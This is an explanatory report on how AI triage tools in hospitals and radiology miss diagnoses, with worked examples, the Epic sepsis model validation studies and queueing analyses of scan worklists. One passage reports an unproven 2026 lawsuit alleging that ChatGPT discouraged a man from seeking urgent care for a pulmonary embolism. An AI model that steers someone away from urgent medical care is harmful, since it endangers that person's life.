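# Missed diagnoses by AI triage tools in clinical settings: how they are investigated and which oversight arrangements reduce them

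## What AI triage tools do and how a diagnosis comes to be missed

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Nurses and doctors have long used questions, examinations and printed scales to do this, and hospitals, general practices and patients now hand part of the work to software. An AI triage tool uses a statistical or machine-learning model, a formula whose settings come from past cases, to rank patients, scans or requests by urgency or to advise how soon someone needs care. Other triage software follows rules written by clinicians. The two can look identical on a screen, but after something has gone wrong, a person often cannot read a model the way they can read written rules.

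Triage determines which patients wait and for how long, but does not diagnose them. A patient put in the wrong place in the queue can be seen too late for treatment to work. A diagnosis is missed when a condition was present and recognisable from the information available, but nobody recognised it in time.

### The tools a patient may meet

Many people use triage software before they see any staff. They enter their symptoms into a symptom checker, which recommends self-care, an appointment or a trip to the emergency department, often with no clinician involved. People also use search engines and general chatbots for the same purpose. The chief medical officer of the health website WebMD put health-related searches at a billion a day, according to *Workshop Explores the ‘Opportunity and Perils’ of Using AI in Medical Diagnosis* (Frueh, 2024).

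General practices increasingly take requests through online forms. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions in England peaked at 8.3 million in October 2025, up from about 2.7 million two years earlier, but cautions that not all of these forms use AI.

In an emergency department, a model may propose an urgency level based on the complaint, age and vital signs that a nurse records when the patient arrives. On the wards, deterioration and sepsis alerts recalculate a patient's risk as new measurements enter the record, and notify staff when it passes a threshold. (Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and delaying treatment is dangerous.) Radiology departments use software that checks each new scan, for signs of bleeding in the brain, for example, and moves suspicious scans to the top of the worklist. The radiologist still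 reads every scan.

AI scribes, which the NHS calls ambient voice technology, listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note or letter. They do not triage patients, but later clinicians rely on those notes when deciding how ill someone is.

Researchers have studied these settings unevenly. Alamoudi and colleagues cite a review of 22 studies of AI-supported triage, of which 19 used real patient data from emergency departments or hospitals. The other three covered primary care through interviews or invented written cases, and none tested a tool on real patient data in routine general practice. But Alamoudi and colleagues also cite work outside that review on an Icelandic model that improved the sorting of patients with respiratory symptoms in community clinics.

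### How a tool can be right about most patients and miss most of the ill ones

In an invented example, a hospital runs a tool on 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have a dangerous condition. The tool scores each patient and notifies staff about every score above a set level, called the alert threshold. At the hospital's first threshold, the tool flags 60 patients, and 8 of them have the condition.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 8 of 20, or 40%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 8 of 60, or 13%. The 12 ill patients the tool doesn't flag are false negatives. If the flag determines who is seen first, those 12 are under-triaged, meaning they are given a lower urgency than their condition warrants. The 52 patients flagged in error are over-triaged, meaning they are given a higher urgency than their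 condition warrants.

For a rare condition, overall accuracy mostly reflects how many patients are healthy. The tool is still right about 936 of the 1,000 patients, but 928 of those are healthy people it correctly did not flag. A program that never flagged anyone would be more accurate, at 98%, but would miss all 20 patients who have the condition.

The hospital can lower the threshold. Suppose the tool then flags 200 patients, including 16 of the 20.

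| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 60 | 200 |
| Ill patients flagged | 8 | 16 |
| Ill patients missed | 12 | 4 |
| False alarms | 52 | 184 |
| Sensitivity | 40% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 8% |
| Right about | 93.6% | 81.2% |

The lower setting catches twice as many ill patients, but it reduces overall accuracy and gives staff three and a half times as many false alarms to work through.

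Published evaluations often lead with another number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen well one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Alamoudi and colleagues report typical values of 0.82 to 0.94 for AI triage. These values measure only ranking and don't reflect where a hospital sets its threshold. Alamoudi and colleagues also report sensitivities often above 0.75, mostly from retrospective studies, written cases and hospital settings. A sensitivity of 0.75 would leave 5 of the 20 patients in the example unflagged.

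### Five routes to a missed diagnosis

Whether a false negative harms anyone depends on what happens next. In *From model failure to system harm*, Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) trace the steps from a flaw in the data or design to the AI's output, the staff's response, a change in care and possibly harm. They stress that a wrong output may do no harm and that harm may still follow a correct one. Missed diagnoses happen in five main ways.

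1. The tool is wrong and staff accept it. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, describe a 2023 US case, Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation. Heart-screening software classed a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal", the physicians followed it, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the case go to trial on the allegation that the physicians should have scrutinised the result or reached the right answer themselves. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and to look less hard for evidence against it, makes this route likelier, as controlled experiments with clinicians have found. Staff do catch some errors. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study of 16 Kenyan clinics that used a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, as an adviser. Reviewers found actively harmful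 recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, so even an accepted error need not show up in outcomes.

2. The tool is right and nobody sees the alert. The message may go to a nurse who has finished her shift, or into a list that no one opens. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found two reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a remote monitoring platform that failed to send emergency alerts to the intended recipients. Neither incident led to a severe outcome. A sensitivity figure would give no hint of this failure, because the model did its part.

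3. The tool is right and a clinician overrules it. Most overruling is correct: at the higher threshold in the example, 52 of 60 flags were false. That makes the exception hard to judge afterwards, since dismissing the true alert felt no different at the time from dismissing the others. Repetition adds to the problem, and Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite evidence that staff accept fewer alerts as notifications pile up. Jason Poff, a radiologist at the US company Radiology Partners, told the workshop that Frueh describes that humans must overrule the AI when it errs. A hospital that follows this advice will overrule some correct flags too.

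4. The tool's silence lowers staff vigilance. Here the tool gives no explicit wrong answer such as "normal"; it simply raises no alert, and staff take that as good news. They should take very little from it. At the higher threshold, 12 of the 940 unflagged patients are ill, a risk of 1.3%, against 2% before anyone ran the tool. Poff described an AI system that failed to spot a patient's brain haemorrhage. With a worklist tool, an unflagged scan also sinks down the queue as flagged ones overtake it, so the patient may wait longer even if the radiologist is as alert as ever.

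5. A false or missing entry in the record misleads a later clinician. The error and the harm can lie months apart, in different buildings. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) reports an account by Raj Ratwani, who directs the human-factors centre at the US hospital group MedStar Health. His organisation's evaluations of AI scribes found multiple errors in each encounter: critical information that the draft left out, or material that should not have been in it. These were drafts, and a clinician can correct a draft before it enters the record. If the clinician does not, a wrongly noted absence of chest pain can mislead the next doctor, and also the next triage tool that reads the record.

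Real cases combine these categories. An alert that staff have learned to ignore, for example, falls between unseen and overruled. Some harm also falls outside the categories. Sebin and Karaman Sebin point out that correct recommendations can overwhelm a referral service, so that even patients the tool never assessed may wait longer.

### How often clinicians miss diagnoses without AI

A tool's missed diagnoses are hard to interpret without knowing how often diagnoses are missed when no tool is used. Andrew Auerbach of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and colleagues carried out the largest study in which physicians reviewed every record for diagnostic errors, and *Diagnostic Errors Are Common in Seriously Ill Hospitalized Adults* (Colliver, 2024) describes its design. The researchers started with more than 24,000 adults who, in 2019, had died in one of 29 US academic medical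 centres or had moved to intensive care after admission. They excluded patients who had gone to intensive care from the emergency department, to avoid counting errors made there, and drew a random sample of 2,428 patients. Two trained physicians checked each record for a missed or delayed diagnosis and then for any resulting harm, and a third settled disagreements.

Reviewers found an error in 550 patients, or 23%. In 436 of them, the error contributed to temporary harm, permanent harm or death. Errors contributed to 121 of the 1,863 deaths, about one in 15. The most common errors were delays rather than outright misses. Staff called a specialist too late, considered an alternative diagnosis too late, or had trouble ordering and interpreting the right test.

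The researchers chose patients who had done badly, so this error rate does not apply to hospitals in general. The senior author, Jeffrey Schnipper, made the same point in a press release from Brigham and Women's Hospital. Studies of less selected patients found lower rates. A Swiss study, *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, took internal medicine patients at five hospitals in 2022 in random order and found errors in 52 of 347 (15%), with harm in 43. HealthDay's *One in 14 Hospitalized Patients Face Harmful Diagnostic Errors* (2024) reports an estimate that about 7% of US general medicine inpatients experience a harmful error. The comparable rates of harmful errors are 12% in the Swiss study and 18% in the UCSF study.

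Emergency departments, where much triage happens, need a different method because patients often go home and later turn up elsewhere. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* used earlier emergency visits as a sign of a possible miss and subtracted the visits that such patients would have made anyway. In one analysis, with a window of up to 30 days, 9.7% of 122,289 stroke admissions had a potential error before the subtraction and 5.7% after it. These figures are inferred from patterns of visits, and nobody read the records to see what the doctor had overlooked.

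The UCSF figures describe ordinary hospital care, which may have included some AI. They do not separate out cases in which software played a part, and some large US hospitals already ran automated alerts in 2019. Still, they give some context for judging a tool's results. If staff alone would also have missed 12 of the 20 ill patients in the example, a tool that misses 12 could help considerably or not at all, depending on whether the staff would have caught the same 8 patients anyway.

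### Why few individual cases are public

Few cases of AI triage tools failing patients are publicly documented, and an individual claim makes news. The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026) reports a July 2026 claim by Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking urgent care and so delayed his treatment for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The allegation remains unproven, and it concerns a consumer product, not a hospital's tool.

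Much of the shortage arises because people don't notice the tool. A late stroke diagnosis looks the same in the notes whether or not software ranked the scan. At the event covered by Healthcare Innovation, Nicoleta Economou, who directs the AI evaluation programme at Duke Health in North Carolina, said there is "still no standard way" to detect AI's contribution to a safety event. Ratwani added that frontline staff may attribute a problem to something completely different. Patients may not know that software influenced their care.

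Those who do suspect the tool may have nowhere to record it. Duke is only now adding a flag for AI to its safety reports. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* lists dozens of fields for a report on a medical device, from the lot number to the reporter's occupation, but none for whether a model's output played a part. Reporters also leave many fields empty. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and found the event's location missing from every one. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, mainly a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter, so the reports contain little about triage. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse event reports for only 36 devices, 5.2% of those it examined, but a device's absence from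 such a database does not show that it is safe.

A more basic problem is that a report on one patient may not reveal a device's fault. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates an 80% chance of a disease in a patient who turns out not to have it. That result doesn't show a malfunction, because about one in five patients with an accurate 80% estimate won't have the disease. If the device gave 100 patients the same estimate and only 30 had the disease, the fault would be clear, but only from their results taken together.

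Court decisions add few cases. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 cases and found 51 decisions on physical injury from AI or other software, some of them outside medicine. Few injury claims reach a published opinion, and claimants struggle when they cannot show how and why the software erred. Parties who settle commonly keep the terms confidential, so the number of settled claims about AI triage is not publicly known. It may well be small, since the chief operating officer of The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics (2025) that most insurers were seeing only limited AI-specific claims. In the UK, the law firm Weightmans says in *When AI Comes To The Coroner's Court* (2026) that coroners' reports raising concerns about AI are likely to start appearing.

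### Why a tool's presence does not show that it caused the miss

The cases that do become public need careful reading because, as the FDA warns, a report does not by itself show that the device caused or contributed to the event. Babic and colleagues describe a case from January 2019 in which a patient had a negative result from HeartFlow, a company whose software analyses heart scans, then developed serious chest pain. A CT scan showed that the first result had been a false negative, and the patient needed urgent cardiac catheterisation. The company reported an injury, investigated, and traced the mistake to one of its analysts, not to the software. That finding is the company's own, and Babic and colleagues would like independent investigation before such reports are submitted.

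Even a real failure of the system may have little to do with the model. Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes an analysis of 266 FDA safety events. Of these, 82% involved problems acquiring the data the AI needed, and 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithms. Problems with how people used the devices were more likely to lead to harm.

To show that a tool caused a missed diagnosis, an investigator therefore has to find out what the tool's output was, who saw it, and whether staff would have made the diagnosis in time without it. Among patients as ill as those in the UCSF sample, clinicians failed to make the diagnosis in time in nearly a quarter of cases.

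## The Epic sepsis model: a hospital alert checked against patient records

Researchers can find the patients a tool missed by checking the records of everyone admitted over some period. They identify who developed the condition and look up how the software had scored those patients beforehand. This method, called a retrospective cohort study, doesn't require them to start from a patient who was harmed. Researchers have repeatedly studied a widely used hospital sepsis alert this way.

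Sepsis occurs when the body's inflammatory response to an infection runs out of control and damages its own organs. It affects 1.7 million US adults a year, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Common symptoms, such as fever and a fast heart rate, resemble those of other conditions. The usual treatment is antibiotics and intravenous fluids, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that associates each hour of delay with a 4% increase in mortality. Software that detects sepsis before staff do could therefore save lives.

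### How the alert works

Epic Systems, a company in Wisconsin, makes the electronic patient record that 56% of US hospitals and health systems were using in 2021, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. Epic also supplied a sepsis model that ran inside the record, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. (Epic's Deterioration Index is a different model.)

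The first version was a penalised logistic regression. The software multiplied each item of patient data by a fixed weight, added up the results and converted the total into a score from 0 to 100. "Penalised" means the developer kept the weights small during training so that the formula would not fit chance patterns. Epic trained it on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The inputs included whether the patient had been given antibiotics.

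The software recalculated the score every 15 or 20 minutes. Each hospital chose its own alert threshold, and Epic recommended one between 5 and 8. At Lee Health in Florida, according to Epic (2019), clinicians who received an alert could order a sepsis treatment protocol, and they then worked through a checklist.

### The Michigan study of 2021

Karandeep Singh, a physician at the University of Michigan, chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning in the university's health system. The health system had a licence for Epic's sepsis model, but nobody outside the company had validated it. Singh and his colleagues did so in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). The study covered all eligible adult admissions between December 2018 and October 2019, a total of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients.

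The researchers needed a definition of sepsis that a computer could apply to all of these records. A stay counted if it met the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance criteria, or if it had a relevant diagnosis code along with two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. By this definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

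The alert threshold was a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range. The model's score reached 6 in 6,971 stays, but it did not reach 6 in 1,709 of the stays with sepsis. The other counts in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

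The model flagged 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other 67%. It flagged 18% of all stays, and 12% of those flagged stays, or about one in eight, were sepsis cases (its positive predictive value). The same percentages appear in Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021). Patients who were not flagged were only slightly less likely to have sepsis, with a rate of 5.4% among unflagged stays compared with 6.6% among all stays.

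The study's own estimate of the workload was higher. If the system alerted once per patient, staff would have to evaluate 15 patients to find one who eventually developed sepsis. This figure must be based on a different count from the table's. If staff re-evaluated patients every time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need to evaluate 109 patients to find one case.

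A sensitivity of 33% would be less worrying if the model had flagged the patients whom staff were overlooking, but it flagged only about 21% of the roughly 870 patients who did not get prompt antibiotics. The study checked who received antibiotics promptly, meaning before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. Staff gave prompt antibiotics to 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed and to all but 183 of the 843 it flagged. Overall, staff treated roughly two-thirds of the sepsis cases promptly, while the model flagged one-third.

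The model identified 183 sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed, which is 7% of all 2,552 sepsis cases, including the many that staff had treated in time. Some reports at the time made the model look much worse by giving 7% as the share of missed patients it had identified. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and Patient Safety Solutions both made this error.

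### Why the timing of a prediction matters

Epic had told customers that its model could correctly tell a patient with sepsis from one without it at least 76% of the time. Researchers at Michigan found that it did so 63% of the time. Both figures are areas under the curve (AUC), which measure how well the model ranks patients by risk, and random guessing would score 50%.

Singh attributed the gap to how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. So Epic had trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he said the disagreement was about the onset and timing of sepsis, and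 he did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

A model can appear to predict sepsis early when its score is rising because a doctor has already started treatment. In a hypothetical case, a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00, then orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics. At 10:15 the software recalculates the score, now with antibiotics in the record, and the score passes 6. At 11:00 a laboratory result completes the formal criteria for sepsis. If a study counts every prediction made before 11:00, the model will appear to have given 45 minutes' warning, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the score passed 6. Researchers call this label leakage, meaning that the data used to make a prediction already contain information about the outcome.

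Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered. They used 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They noted when staff first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe illness. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. They then scored the model repeatedly, each time discarding the predictions made after a given moment.

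| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

When they discarded only predictions made after a blood culture had been ordered, the AUC was 0.53. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes the tool as correct 87%, 62% and 53% of the time, but these figures are AUC values. They don't mean that the tool recognised 87% of sepsis cases or that 87% of its alerts were right.

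The drop to 0.47 means that the model ranked patients no better than chance before staff had acted. By that point, it would have flagged one in five sepsis cases. Much of its apparent accuracy came from orders that clinicians had placed because they already suspected sepsis.

But leakage does not account for the whole drop. Less data of any kind is available earlier in a stay, so a model without access to orders would also do worse. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model using only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUC fell by 0.09 over the same change, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47. The study's use of each patient's highest score before the cut-off may also have contributed. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five hours, while patients without it stayed for a median of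 86 hours, which may have given the software longer to produce a high score for them.

The model also performed poorly at other hospitals, to varying degrees. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the first version in two county emergency departments in Texas. Sensitivity was 14.7% within six hours, and the median lead time was zero minutes, so the typical alert gave no advance warning. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) describes a comparison of nine hospitals. The model did worse at those where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common.

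### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 study. In a statement quoted by Jercich, the company said the researchers had used a hypothetical configuration, without the tuning a hospital should do before switching the model on. It also said they had picked a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases, and that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses.

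The objection about the threshold is fair for false alarms but not for missed cases, because raising the threshold can only increase misses. Epic itself said that a model set to reduce false positives "may miss some patients who will become septic". The threshold also doesn't affect the AUC, which was the study's main result. The objection about tuning is stronger, because the study tested the model as supplied and could not show how a locally adjusted one would have performed.

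Epic also cited these 183 patients in the model's favor, saying that the model would likely have identified them if the hospital had used it in real time, and that they might otherwise have been missed. That is a reasonable reading, provided that staff had acted on the alerts. They would have had to check 6,971 flagged stays, or 38 for each of the 183 patients. Whether the benefit justifies that work depends on how long each check takes and what the staff would otherwise be doing.

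### The second version

In November 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds together the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Hospitals can tune it on records of their own past patients. Epic also switched to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis based on suspected infection with organ dysfunction. A company spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that Sepsis-3 did not exist when Epic developed its first model.

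The largest independent test so far is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, February 2026), whose first author, Andrew Wong, also led the 2021 study. It followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, starting at each site when the new version went live. The old version kept running silently, which allowed a comparison on the same patients. All four sites had tuned the new model beforehand.

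| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before sepsis criteria were met | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians' first relevant order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score that flags 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for want of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

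The new version outperformed the old one at every site and every threshold. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. More importantly, the new version performed almost as well when limited to predictions made before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Among the patients it correctly flagged, it was ahead of clinicians by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site. This is good evidence that Epic largely fixed the timing problem, at least in hospitals that tune the model.

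The researchers set sensitivity at 60% in this study so that they could compare the sites, but a hospital could set its threshold to catch more or fewer cases. At 60% sensitivity, the model flagged between four and eight patients for each true case. If staff responded to every high score, they would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis within the next 12 hours. The threshold needed to reach 60% also varied widely between sites. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases.

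The last row of the table matters for missed diagnoses. On Epic's advice, the study ignored scores from the first hour of care if the patient had no complete blood count yet, because those scores are unreliable. It then excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour, which removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. None of the excluded patients had a usable score before sepsis began. If they are counted as having had no alert, a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches 42% of all cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

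A result from elsewhere looks similar. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 over 31,951 hospital stays and, at a single threshold of 25, a sensitivity of 62% and a positive predictive value of 14.5%. That threshold is far above the range Epic recommended for the model's first version, so the study probably tested the second.

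The 2021 figures therefore no longer describe the model Epic offers, but they may still apply in hospitals that use the original version. According to Wong and colleagues, Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the new version, and that more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### What patient records can establish

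A retrospective cohort study can measure how often a tool misses a condition because it includes the patients the tool did not flag. In the Michigan table, these are the 31,484 hospital stays in the lower row, for which nobody had any reason to file a report. The 2026 study followed patients forward from the date of installation, but it also relied on automatically labelled records and has many of the same weaknesses. A hospital that wants to know its own miss rate has to audit its unflagged patients too.

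The measured miss rate depends on how researchers identify sepsis. The 2026 study applied Sepsis-3, which infers suspected infection from a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis nobody suspected, and who received neither, are not counted as sepsis cases. These are the worst misses, because both the tool and the staff failed, and excluding them means the true miss rate could be higher than any of these studies suggest. Physician review of the records, as in the UCSF study of seriously ill patients, would find some of these cases, but hardly anyone could afford it for 227,091 encounters.

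A live alert can also change the records used to judge it. If an alert leads a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient with abnormal organ function but no infection, the patient may then meet the Sepsis-3 criteria, and the false alarm would be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their accuracy figures. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version was introduced, which is reassuring, although the sites had already been using alerts from the old one.

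Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing models on invented patients, because they don't have to infer from antibiotic orders whether the patient was seriously ill. A 2025 study in *Communications Medicine* tested models that predict whether a hospital patient will die. With guidance from doctors, its researchers generated cases with severely abnormal measurements, some worsening over time, and checked whether the predicted risk rose as it should. The models failed to respond to about 66% of the critical injuries. These were research models, not Epic's, and the 66% isn't a miss rate for any real ward, because the researchers chose which cases to generate.

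In the 2021 study, the tool almost certainly harmed no one by failing to send an alert. The researchers had removed the stays in which the system could have sent alerts, as Kamran and colleagues note, so staff were not waiting for a warning that failed to come. The 1,709 misses are patients whom the model would not have flagged had it been switched on. About 1,025 of them got prompt antibiotics anyway. The other 680 or so did not, but the records cannot show how many would have done better with faster treatment, or whether staff who relied on an alert would have been slower still.

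Testing whether an alert changes outcomes requires comparing similar patients with and without it. Epic cited a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated its system with 4% lower sepsis mortality. In 2019 it also advertised that mortality at Lee Health had fallen 20% since 2015. The Lee Health figure compares different years, and the hospital introduced a checklist along with the alert, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the model.

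MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomised comparison in its emergency department. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that staff saw the alerts for 285 patients, while the researchers silenced them for 313 others. Patients whose alerts reached the staff got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital on average.

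This result is compatible with a high miss rate. The trial compared flagged patients whose alerts staff saw with those whose alerts staff didn't see, so it shows that an alert can help flagged patients. The trial doesn't show whether staff become less watchful over patients the model doesn't flag.

The 33% figure and any trial result are averages across patients, so neither would show whether a missed alert contributed to the death of a particular patient with sepsis. To find out, an investigator would need that patient's scores with their times, the alert threshold in use that day, and an account of what the nurses and doctors saw and were already planning to do.

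## Software that reorders brain scans: what device incident reports reveal

When a sepsis alert fails to fire, staff have to notice the illness without it. Radiology departments have another safeguard, because a radiologist reads every scan whether or not the software flags it. A false negative should therefore only delay the reading, but delay can leave a stroke patient disabled. Some clinicians may also have taken the absence of a flag to mean that the scan was clear, a risk the FDA warned about in 2022. The FDA also runs the public database in which such incidents should appear.

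The tools check scans for two main emergencies. A large vessel occlusion (LVO) is a blockage, usually a clot, that causes a stroke by cutting off blood flow through one of the brain's large arteries. An intracranial haemorrhage is bleeding inside the skull. Radiologists usually look for an LVO on a CT angiogram, a scan taken after an injection of dye, and for bleeding on a plain CT scan.

### What the software may do

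In February 2018 the FDA authorised Viz.ai's ContaCT, an LVO tool. Innolitics, a firm that republishes FDA device records, lists it as "notification-only", meaning that it alerts a specialist to a suspicious scan while the scan goes through the usual reading. Other products move flagged scans to the top of the radiologist's worklist. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025), by Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues at the FDA, reports that the agency has cleared more than 87 AI triage devices for radiology. *AI in imaging* found that 69% of the devices in the FDA's category for such software examine CT scans of the head.

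The FDA clears these tools to notify clinicians and prioritise scans, but not to diagnose or to remove any scan from the radiologist's queue. The label of one product, BriefCase-Triage, describes a pop-up message that gives the clinician a compressed preview of the scan. According to the record that Innolitics reproduces, the preview is not for diagnosis, and the clinician must open the full images.

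Mastrianni and colleagues averaged the accuracy figures in the FDA's public summaries. Twelve LVO tools averaged 92% sensitivity and 91% specificity. (Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool correctly does not flag.) Twelve tools that look for bleeding averaged 94% sensitivity and 93% specificity.

If 125 of a hospital's 1,000 angiograms showed an LVO, a proportion that Mastrianni and colleagues took from earlier research, the average tool would flag 115 of those 125, miss 10 and raise 75 false alarms. If only 50 showed an LVO, it would flag 46 and raise 81 false alarms, so most of its flags would be wrong.

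### How an unflagged scan loses its place

In an invented example, eight scans are waiting at 2.00 pm for one radiologist, who takes 10 minutes over each. The third scan belongs to a woman with a blocked artery. Without software to reorder the queue, the radiologist opens it at 2.20.

Suppose the software misses her blockage and flags three of the five scans behind hers. One shows a real bleed and the other two are false alarms. The radiologist reads those three, then the two scans that arrived before hers, and opens hers at 2.50. If the software had flagged her scan too, the radiologist would have opened it at 2.00.

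The software has delayed the reading of her scan by 30 minutes compared with an ordinary queue, and false alarms account for 20 of those minutes. Her delay equals the number of flagged scans that arrived after hers but were read first, multiplied by the time it takes to read each one. Flagged scans that arrived before hers don't add to the delay, because the radiologist would have read them first anyway.

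| Flagged scans that overtake hers | 5 minutes per scan | 10 minutes per scan | 20 minutes per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 real bleed | 5 minutes' delay | 10 | 20 |
| 1 real bleed, 2 false alarms | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| 1 real bleed, 4 false alarms | 25 | 50 | 100 |

More scans also arrive while she waits, and each flagged one that comes in before 2.50 pushes her back by another 10 minutes. To allow for this, researchers use queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, also from the FDA, start from this relation:

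Average wait of ill patients = sensitivity × wait of flagged scans + (1 − sensitivity) × wait of unflagged scans

In one of their clinics, a single radiologist takes an average of 10 minutes per scan and is busy 80% of the time. One scan in ten shows the disease. The tool flags 95% of the scans that show the disease and 11% of those that don't, and the radiologist interrupts the current scan to read a flagged one. The table applies the standard formulas for such a queue to this clinic and two variations on it.

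| | Average wait without software | Wait if flagged | Wait if missed | Delay caused by the miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic as described | 40 minutes | 2 | 49 | 9 |
| Tool falsely flags 30% of healthy scans | 40 | 4 | 61 | 21 |
| Reading takes 11 minutes, same number of scans | 81 | 2 | 100 | 19 |

In the clinic described here, the tool cuts ill patients' average wait from 40 minutes to about 4. Thompson and colleagues also calculate a saving of about 36 minutes for nearly the same tool. Elsewhere in the paper they give a saving of about an hour for this clinic, which cannot be right if the average wait was only 40 minutes. The new average is low because it mostly reflects the 95% of ill patients whom the tool flags, but the other 5% wait longer than they would have without it.

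The last row of the table matters for short-staffed departments. One extra minute per scan doubles the delay for a missed patient, because it raises the share of time the radiologist is busy from 80% to 88% and lengthens the whole queue.

*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) compared a model's predictions of the time saved by AI triage with real records of scans for blood clots in the lung. The predicted savings fell within the margin of error of the observed ones. The model also predicted that adding a fourth radiologist during working hours would reduce the time saved to almost nothing. With hardly any queue, a scan that the software missed would also be delayed little.

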